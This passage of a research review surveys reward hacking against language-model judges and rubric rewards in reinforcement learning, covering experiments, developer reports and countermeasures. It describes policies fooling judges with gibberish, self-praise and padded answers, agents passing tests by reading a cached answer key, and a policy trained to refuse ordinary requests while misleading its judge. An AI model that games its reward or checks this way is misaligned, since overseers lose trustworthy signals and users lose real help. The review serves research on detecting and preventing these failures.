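The combination worked well with an off-the-shelf judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and averaged the accuracy of each run's best checkpoint over six mathematics benchmarks. The average was 41.0 before training, 55.0 after training with the program alone and 57.3 with the judge added. Training took about a quarter longer with the judge, but the program alone didn't reach the same accuracy when given more computation.

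They also checked for hacking by having GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. GPT-4o is a fairly trustworthy reference because it also had the answer key and agreed almost perfectly with two human annotators on 1,000 ordinary answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

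### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

The researchers then tried to improve the judge by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own evaluations that agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts. On answers that the program had rejected, the judge's precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

After about 450 training steps with this judge, the training reward jumped while the reward assigned by GPT-4o began to fall, and the policy's accuracy eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with a long string of gibberish. It gained the extra reward by exploiting the judge, which the design made likely because a program comparing "{" with an answer key would reject it.

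The same thing happened on a second mathematics dataset and a general science dataset. The table compares the fine-tuned judge with general-verifier, a judge of the same size that another team trained to check answers. The first two rows give averages over the six mathematics benchmarks, and the last gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test.

| Training data | Program alone | With fine-tuned judge | With general-verifier |
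|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge scored slightly below the untrained model's 36.4. These benchmarks have answer keys, so the lower scores don't depend on any model's judgment. General-verifier's results show that specialized training doesn't always make a judge worse for this purpose.

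To test how easily the judges could be fooled, Huang and colleagues gave them 13 kinds of answers with no mathematical content. Fine-tuning raised the average share that the judge accepted from 12.3% to 18.8%. But these acceptance rates poorly predicted what the policies exploited in training. The original judge accepted 23.6% of answers consisting of empty symbols, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this flaw. Fine-tuning roughly halved the acceptance rate for gibberish, from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet gibberish was one of the two exploits found by the policy trained against the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find the original judge's flaws. Lyu and colleagues explained results with the same two judges by exposure, and the same explanation may apply here: the policy may not have written patterns that fool the original judge often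 enough.

Larger judges can have the same flaw. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which single symbols and generic opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%.

One discriminative verifier, xVerify-3B, did hold up as a judge in training. A discriminative verifier gives its verdict directly, while a generative one first writes out its reasoning. xVerify-3B accepted only 0.4% of the answers with no content. With it as judge, the training reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004 over 550 steps, and the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% with the off-the-shelf judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer a judge's written reasoning. If an answer begins by asserting that it is correct, a generative verifier may build on that assertion.

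This explanation is plausible, but xVerify-3B also has twice as many parameters as the fine-tuned judge and learned from different data. The training data could be the reason, but size is unlikely to be, since a version with 0.5 billion parameters accepted even fewer of these answers. There was also only one training run, on questions with short answers.

AI agents can exploit judges in the same way. *Gaia2* (2026), an agent benchmark, describes reinforcement learning against its own verifier, which uses a language model for its softer checks. The agent learned to produce output so complicated that the judge passed it by mistake. This happened in search tasks, which require only one action that changes anything, so a single mistaken verdict could greatly increase the agent's reward.

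### Weak and strong judges with the same rubrics

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Mahmoud and colleagues used the panel of three frontier models introduced earlier as their reference. The panel applies the same rubrics and formula as the training judge, so any difference between the two rewards must come from differences in the verdicts.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained policy's responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% of the verdicts in each subject.

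A rising reward can come from better answers, from more judge errors or from both. To separate these, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just learned to get credit for. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that the panel unanimously rejects:

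exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt. N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise, and w is its weight. Suppose the judge starts to credit c1, the bleeding warning (weight 5), and c2, the dose limit (weight 3), in the policy's answer to the warfarin question. The panel agrees about c1, but all three members find that the dose limit is missing. The exploitation rate for this prompt is then 3/8, or 37.5%. If any panel member had accepted c2, the rate would have been zero.

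| Subject | Judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly credited weight was undeserved according to the panel. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

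A share like this can rise just because the policy is running out of real improvements. That probably explains part of the increase, but the number of wrongly credited criteria also grew. The high starting values are less informative because some verdicts change between checkpoints by chance, and a chance switch to "met" is often a mistake. The rate would therefore be above zero even if the policy were learning nothing harmful.

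Training with the weak judge still improved the policy for a while. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern, rising from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and falling to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. The policy therefore improved less with the weak judge than with the strong one, but still finished better than it started.

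Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw larger declines in longer runs. They trained Qwen3-8B with standard rubric rewards judged by GPT-4o mini, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses every 20 steps. On a difficult subset of HealthBench, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

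Yang and colleagues point out that this pattern can't arise just because Claude is a harsher grader, since a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by the same amount and can't make one curve fall while the other rises. Errors that changed along with the policy could produce it, for instance if Claude gave unfairly low scores to a style that was becoming more common. The two curves alone can't rule this out, but the researchers also found that the policy's responses had become less varied and more like templates, which makes hacking the likelier explanation.

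The choice of training judge can matter a lot, even among capable models. *Judging the Judges* reports a substantial spread in final scores after training the same small policy against each of five frontier and open-weight judges.

### How the judges went wrong

From their four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. They sorted them into three types. The examples here illustrate each type with the warfarin rubric.

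| Type of error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Crediting c2 for naming paracetamol without its dose limit |
| The judge treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Crediting c1 because the response says to ask a doctor first, with no mention of bleeding |
| The judge matches the topic or a related idea, not the exact claim | 29.4% | Crediting c1 for a warning about stomach upset |

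The judges' most common specific error, at 32.9% of cases, was to accept a response that had only one of the two elements a criterion required. They did this even though their instructions were to return true only if the response met every part of the criterion.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. This suggests that the policy wrote more of the kind of response that the judge already tended to overrate, rather than finding new tricks, as one would expect if a judge's general tendencies are the easiest flaws to find. The evidence is limited, because such broad categories could hide new exploits, and because GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, wrote the descriptions that the researchers used to define the types.

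Part of a reward can also depend on wording alone. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a reward model that grades each step of a solution, in which rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward.

### A warning sign inside the policy

Calculating the exploitation rate requires running three frontier models at every checkpoint, which many developers can't afford. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics.

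For each test prompt, the policy writes ten responses with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds each response with the rubric and without it:

gap = average of [log P(response | prompt) − log P(response | prompt and rubric)]

Each log-probability is an average per token, so longer responses don't count for more. The gap is normally negative, because the rubric makes these responses more likely. A gap of −0.2 means a typical token is about 0.82 times as probable without the rubric as with it. If the gap approaches zero, the policy now answers without the rubric much as it would with it.

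Responses written with the rubric in view make a good target because they score much higher on the rubric. In medicine, even the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, compared with 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The policy could already meet most of the criteria when it knew them, which suggests that much of what it had to learn was what a good answer should include.

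In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, while the training judge's reward kept rising until the end or very near it. A developer watching the gap would have known when to stop, but the benefit would have been small. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the training reward's peak lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points of the panel's reward on a 100-point scale, while using the gap to decide when to stop lost at most 0.13.

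The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric is incomplete. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint. Those runs were healthy by the rubric's standard, but the answers had become worse in ways that the rubric didn't measure.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the model it started from, using answers to 500 prompts. The same three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they graded without them.

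Errors by the training judge can't explain this disagreement, because stronger judges applying the same rubrics also preferred the trained policy. The ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
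| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight was on presence-based criteria, which depend on whether a response contains a fact, a disclaimer or a stylistic feature. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require checking for errors or unwanted content. A rubric author can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

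Over training, the share of presence-based criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a standard sentence can satisfy many of those criteria. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The warfarin rubric sets a 150-word limit, but the limit carries only 1/13 of the weight, so it would be worth breaking to meet almost any other criterion.

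Longer answers also contained more false statements. When the researchers compared checkpoints on the same prompt, responses that met more presence-based criteria made more factual claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. These are correlations, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by training on rubrics with a different balance of criteria.

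The 78.4% should be discounted somewhat, for two reasons. First, the instructions for grading without rubrics weren't neutral. They told the judges to count false claims and to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors, but someone who values thoroughness might weigh these qualities differently. Second, the preference was weaker on HealthBench. Among prompts where both ways of grading produced a clear majority, the judges preferred the original model on 82% of the original prompts but only 57% of the HealthBench prompts. The policy's answers to HealthBench questions had also grown less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8, which is consistent with length having caused much of the damage.

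A stronger judge still reduced the harm. When GPT-5.4 graded responses without rubrics, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Judge errors therefore probably caused more than half of the decline seen with the weak judge. The rest remained even with the strong judge, which agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts.

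A smaller experiment also suggests that policies improve most on criteria they can meet through presentation. In their paper on *Autorubric*, an open-source system for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 321 instruction-following prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. The policy improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and continued to fail some criteria about content and facts. The finding is tentative because they sorted the criteria by keyword and used only a few groups of responses per checkpoint.

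The gains were also modest. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints, then fell to 0.629 later in the run. The training judge's score fell too, so the late decline isn't reward hacking. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new responses from the original model and the best checkpoint, the gain was 0.023, small enough to be chance. Responses at that checkpoint were a third shorter than the original model's, so rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. These prompts gave explicit instructions, and padding an answer does little to satisfy an instruction about format.

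### Judges that reason before they score

If weak judges make more errors, a judge that reasons before scoring might be safer to train against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general user requests and a single quality score from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the scores of a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the smaller judges scored directly, and others reasoned first. They then trained policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

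Every policy trained with a judge that scored directly ended up hacking it. The policy's training reward approached the maximum of 9 while its reference score fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving the judge a rubric that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each request made it more accurate but didn't prevent the hacking. Policies trained with reasoning judges received very high scores from the reference, provided the judge had learned from the reference's written reasoning as well as its scores.

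| Training judge | Agreement with reference | Policy's score from reference |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, direct | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, learned from scores only | 86.0 | Failed to reach a high level |
| 4 billion, reasoning, learned from reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning, learned from reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

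Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100, on a fixed set of responses. It did not predict the outcome of training. The direct judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, and the judge with the lowest agreement produced one of the successful policies.

When Liu and colleagues read the successful policies' responses, however, they found that the reference had been giving high scores to answers that were useless to the user. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that misled the judge into approving it, and it did so in all of the more than 100 responses they inspected. They rewrote the reference's instructions several times to target this behavior, but the reference still failed to detect it.

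The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. GPT-4.1 judged the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, where the policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for o3.

Learning to reason like the reference, GPT-OSS-120B, made the reasoning judges successful, but it may also explain why policies trained with them could fool the reference. These smaller judges probably picked up some of its weaknesses, so text that misleads them is likely to mislead it too. Policies trained with judges that had learned only from the reference's scores fooled those judges but not the reference.

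The result also fits Huang and colleagues' suggestion that a misleading response can influence a judge through the judge's written reasoning. But policies also hacked all the judges that scored directly, so a direct verdict doesn't prevent hacking in general. xVerify-3B may have resisted hacking because comparing a short answer with a key is a much narrower task than rating a whole response.

### References that are also models

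Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how a model used as a reference can miss reward hacking entirely. If the training judge and the reference share a flaw, a policy that exploits it raises both scores, so they don't diverge. Anyone looking only at the scores in this experiment would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved reward hacking.

This matters for Mahmoud and colleagues' results because their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also the reference model for Liu and colleagues. With this judge, the exploitation rate stayed flat throughout the run of about 475 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the reference's scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then rose sharply, apparently when the policies found the deception. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to compare step counts directly. One used rubrics and a KL penalty, and the other had neither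 in its main runs. Still, a flat rate over 475 steps is weak evidence that a judge would withstand longer training.

A panel of models from three companies should be harder to fool than one model, but its members make some of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier judges, even those from different providers. At 0.21, a panel of three would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges, compared with 1.7 at the correlation Kohli found.

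Shared errors make the exploitation rate too low. A credit counts as undeserved only if all three panel members reject it, so the rate leaves out any flaw that the training judge shares with even one of them. A developer would also find these flaws the hardest to detect by other means.

The panel can also be wrong in the other direction, by rejecting something that deserved credit. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro-F1:

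| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Panel's unanimous rejections | 80.5 | 80.3 |

By this measure, the strong training judge was as good as the panel checking it, so there was little reason to assume that the panel was right when the two disagreed. Some of the 15% to 21% exploitation rate in medicine may therefore be due to the panel's mistakes. The contrast between the weak and strong judges is better supported, because the weak judge also scored lower against the experts' labels. But the experts had graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so this comparison can't show how well the panel grades responses from a policy trained against a judge for hundreds of steps.

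Evidence from answer keys avoids these problems, so the fall in Huang and colleagues' benchmark scores is the strongest evidence of harm in any of these experiments. For open-ended answers, the nearest equivalent would be to have physicians compare responses from before and after training without knowing which was which, but Mahmoud and colleagues used experts only to check the judges. They also trained just one policy for each combination of settings, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

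## What developers report from systems in use

Developers usually describe an exploit that someone noticed, the change the team made, and whether the team thinks the change worked. They rarely publish exploitation rates or repeated runs for the models they train. Their accounts are still useful because they cover larger models than most of the experiments do, and because several teams describe nearly the same exploit.

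### Answers that praise themselves

Moonshot AI's K2 grades its own responses to requests that have no checkable answer. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 writes several responses, then acts as a critic and ranks them by comparing pairs. The critic uses core rubrics on clarity, conversation and objectivity, rubrics that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of instruction, and two rules against reward hacking. One rule bans opening with a compliment to the user or the question. The other bans any sentence explaining why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request.

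Nobody could calculate K2's reward from these texts, because Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory but otherwise lets the critic weigh them against its "internal priors". This is implicit aggregation, performed by the model being trained. Moonshot also keeps training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, which it expects to improve the critic's judgment on subjective tasks. For instruction following, code checks constraints such as length, a judge checks the rest, and an extra layer looks for responses that falsely claim to have complied.

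A month later, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, described similar behavior in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They trained the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B in stages, drawing on a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. In the early stages, which covered only a few capabilities, the model learned to exploit particular criteria, and sudden jumps in reward made further training pointless. The researchers collected the responses with abnormally high rewards, sorted them into patterns and wrote a "defense rubric" for all later stages. This rubric gives zero to any response that contains praise for the user's question or for the response itself, whatever its other merits.

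He, Li and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions (*AdvancedIF*, 2025). A response earned a reward of 1 if the judge model found that it met every criterion in the rubric, and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the policy began adding remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" The team fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the response be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations and that its last sentence be complete.

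In one of their examples, such a repair only partly worked. The prompt asks for an invitation to a child's birthday party with only five exclamation points. A policy trained against the original judge wrote the invitation, added a muddled count of its exclamation points, and then rewrote the whole text several times. A policy trained against the fine-tuned judge wrote one tidy invitation without this visible exploit, but it used ten exclamation points, an error that a line of code could have caught.

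He and colleagues write that the two added criteria "fully address this issue". When they removed the criteria, the self-evaluations and overlong responses returned. This is the closest any of the three reports comes to a controlled test, but the evidence is a pair of example responses, with no counts. The policy's score on their own benchmark, as graded by o3-mini, rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. Its score on IFEval, which uses code to grade responses, rose from 89.9% to 90.0%, although a model that already scores 90% has little room to improve.

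The three teams used different models and judges, so the overlap suggests that judges in general tend to accept a response's claims about its own quality. The reports aren't fully independent, since He and colleagues cite the other two and may have known what to look for. Wang and colleagues, who reproduced self-praise with a planted bias, list further reports of self-praise, as well as reports of flattery and excessive length. They caution that a real judge has many biases at once, so an exploit seen in ordinary training can seldom be traced to a single bias.

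*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a baseline policy whose responses increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt requested. The judge could still give these responses high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers used phrase matching to find the claims and had a model regrade those responses without adding any criteria to the rubric. The grader had to quote the text that earned each criterion, and the response lost the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. Phrase matching would miss claims in unexpected words, so the researchers applied stricter grading to every response in their final evaluation.

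### A reward that leaked into the rest of the model

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a rewarded habit that took months to trace. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward used a rubric or whether a model did the judging, so the case is evidence about style rewards in general.

In November 2025, OpenAI staff found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1. The cause became clearer only after GPT-5.4, when they noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. By those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. The team then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

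OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI thinks that later training spread the habit, especially where the company reused the model's own outputs as fine-tuning examples. It removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before these changes, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

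People noticed the problem because "goblin" is a strange word, not because a test score fell. A single use in one answer looked harmless. A habit made of ordinary words, such as stating every recommendation a little too firmly, could probably have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Optimizing prompts against a judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) catalogs eleven kinds of failure from several months of automated prompt optimization in contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In these systems, one language model rewrites another's instructions, and the software keeps the versions that score better. The models' weights never change, so the evidence applies only indirectly to training. A prompt optimizer can work from a written diagnosis of why answers failed, but GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the policy samples.

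One judge compared an agent's explanation of a contract problem with a human reviewer's. The optimizer found that the judge favored certain keywords and had the agent wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding problems. The compliance suites where a judge graded explanations had at most 19 cases each, so 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. The two percentages therefore cover different numbers of cases, even if they come from the same suite.

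Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of directories.

| Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches with the labels | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| Score cap for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
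| Score cap for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 0.72 |
| Reasons written before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Rewriting the rubric four times didn't help, but making the judge write its reasons before its score helped somewhat. Wahi concludes that rubric text is only advice to a judge, whereas having to write reasons first prevents the judge from settling on a score and then justifying it. The explanation is plausible, but the final prompt matched the labels for only three more directories than the original did, in single runs with one family of models. Engineers had scored just 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the other 39. In tests on fixed responses, reasoning first improved Pan and colleagues' judge but slightly hurt most of Hisada and colleagues' judges.

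The plateau doesn't contradict Meta's experience with added criteria. Wahi wanted the judge to weigh the severity of defects as an engineer would, which takes judgment. Under Meta's new criteria, the judge only had to find a particular kind of sentence, which is much easier.

Parts of these systems other than the judge also failed. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. This made the judge's output unreadable, and the surrounding code silently entered a score of 3 for everything. Because human scores were closer to 3 than the judge's had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software promoted the placeholder as the best rubric. In another case, agents with access to files found the answer key among cached results and passed all 47 tests. In a sealed environment, the same system passed 68.1%. The cheating came to light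 because one defective test required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which an agent without the answer key would not do.

Exact checks in code did not prevent either failure. The optimizer and the agents found the easiest way to raise the score, and an exact check gave no protection when the mistake was in its own error handling or file permissions. Wahi still recommends letting mechanical checks overrule a model's approval. Over about 50 rounds of optimization, the automatic gates stopped or reversed 13 changes, including six that a reviewing model had approved and that then lowered the pass rate.

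### Which failures reach a report

These accounts can't show how common any failure is. Wahi warns against inferring frequencies from a list of failures found during other work. The training teams describe self-praise but don't report what share of responses or runs contained it.

These reports also depend on what people happened to notice. A compliment, a boast or a goblin is easy to spot in a single answer. The most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found, giving credit for a criterion that is only partly met, is harder to spot because the answer looks normal. None of the three training teams describes that error, but their judges probably made it at least sometimes.

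It is also unclear what would have happened without the repairs, and finding out would take controlled trials. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues credit their defense rubric with longer and more stable training. But they introduced it between stages, just as the tasks became more varied, and training on many kinds of task may itself make it harder for a policy to exploit one criterion. Moonshot's account of its two rules includes no comparison run without them.

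### Rubrics that grow by patching

Moonshot, Ant Group and Meta each added a rule against the exploit they had just seen, while OpenAI removed a reward. By 2026, researchers were automating the addition of such rules. *AMARIS* (2026) has a language model revise the rubric during training. Its "Defensive Mode" for reward hacking requires the model to immediately patch the wording that allowed the hack and add a penalty, which must be larger than the last one if the hack has appeared before. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system for training research agents, as continuously generating negative rules for new exploits.

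*CARE* (2026) distinguishes a criterion with a loophole from a rubric that fails to cover some new behavior. Only missing coverage calls for another criterion, since rewording can close a loophole without lengthening the rubric. But there is little pressure to keep a rubric short. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a method for learning criteria from experts' comments, instructs a model to sharpen existing criteria first, then to add new ones where needed even if the count grows, and never to remove one just for compactness. That caution is sensible, because the revisers in Asgari and colleagues' tests often deleted useful checks. Such practices probably make rubrics grow steadily, but none of these sources tracks a rubric's length over a whole project.

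Adding rules to a rubric can weaken the existing ones. Suppose Moonshot's two bans are added to the warfarin rubric as faults with a weight of 2 each. The total weight rises from 13 to 17, and the judged share of it rises from 12/13 to 16/17. A reply that omits the bleeding warning now loses 5/17 (29%) of the full reward instead of 5/13 (38%). An empty reply's score rises from 5/13 to 9/17, more than half the full reward, because it contains no compliments or boasts.

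A veto avoids this dilution but makes every mistaken verdict more harmful. One pattern in Ant Group's defense rubric is "this" followed by "article" or "document", then "is" and a word of praise. If a user asks for an opinion of an essay and the model replies "This article is excellent", a judge that applies the pattern literally will give the reply zero. Meta's all-or-nothing reward has a similar problem, since every added criterion gives the judge another chance to fail a correct answer.

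Readability also suffers. Ant Group's patch takes several hundred words to define two features, including a step-by-step procedure, keyword lists and worked examples. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues call it a deterministic filter, but they print a prompt for a language model, so its verdicts are as opaque as any other judge's. Under the AMARIS instructions, a penalty's size comes to reflect how often an exploit has returned, which a reader could easily mistake for how much harm the exploit does. Even exact rules can become inconsistent as their number grows. In Wahi's system, the written instructions allowed four edits and three examples per revision, while the code rejected anything beyond two edits and one example. The optimizer appears to have followed its instructions in two of the 13 changes that were blocked.

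The wording of a short patch can be just as misleading. Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may overstate its certainty, partly because its rules against reward hacking penalize phrases such as "I might be wrong". Yet the two rules printed in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* mention only compliments and explanations of why a response is good. Either the printed versions are abridged or the critic applies them more broadly than they are worded. Reading both rules would give no reason to expect the model to hedge less, and an answer about warfarin might then leave out the advice to check with a doctor.

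## Trials of countermeasures

A rule against compliments blocks an exploit that someone has already noticed. Researchers have also tested broader methods, intended to work against exploits that nobody has found yet. Some of these let a developer learn more about a reward by reading it. Others make the judge harder to fool without making the reward easier to understand. These can still be useful, but the policy may find another weakness, as it did within 10 or 20 steps when Lyu and colleagues masked the pattern it was exploiting.

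### Moving criteria into code

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models that answer questions about images. Each criterion in their rubrics has a tag showing whether code can check it. If it can, a language model copies out the value given in the response, such as an option letter, a time or an object's position, and a program compares it with the target. For the remaining criteria, the same language model judges the response and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

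The extractor isn't given the target, so it can't copy the right answer from it. Neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, so they can't work out the answer themselves and credit the response with it. The rubric's author also mustn't have the extractor return a judgment in place of a value, for instance by having it return "true" for "the man is wearing a red hat" and then having code check that "true" equals "true".

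In the data used to train the extractor and judge, 61% of the 58,224 criteria were assigned to code rather than to the judge. If all criteria had equal weight, the judge would account for 39% of the total weight. That figure understates the reliance on neural networks, because the extractor is one too. But the extractor answers a narrower question, such as "What dose does the response give?" instead of "Does the response give the right dose?", and a person can easily check its answer against the response.

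In the warfarin rubric, an extractor could copy out the alternative drug and its dose limit for c2, and code could look them up in a table. This would lower the judge's share of the rubric's weight from 12/13 to 9/13. The judge would still score c1 and c4, because whether a text warns clearly about bleeding depends on its meaning. Once every response in a group met c2 and c3, the judge's scores alone would again determine which responses training reinforced.

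Yu and colleagues tested the scoring model on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. The table shows the model's accuracy on the ordinary responses, then its false-positive rates on three kinds of faulty response.

| Set-up | Accuracy, ordinary | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Images visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
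| Targets not hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No code, judge only | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

A developer who tested only ordinary responses would have chosen the version without code, although adding code lowered the false-positive rate on adversarial responses by only about three points. With the full method, that rate was 21.4% on the criteria that code checked and 13.7% on the judged ones. Because the two sets of criteria differ, these rates don't show that extraction is easier to fool than judgment, but they do show that a policy could attack the extractor. Some adversarial responses contained good reasoning but ended with the wrong answer. If the extractor copies the right value from the reasoning, the code will accept that value despite the wrong answer.

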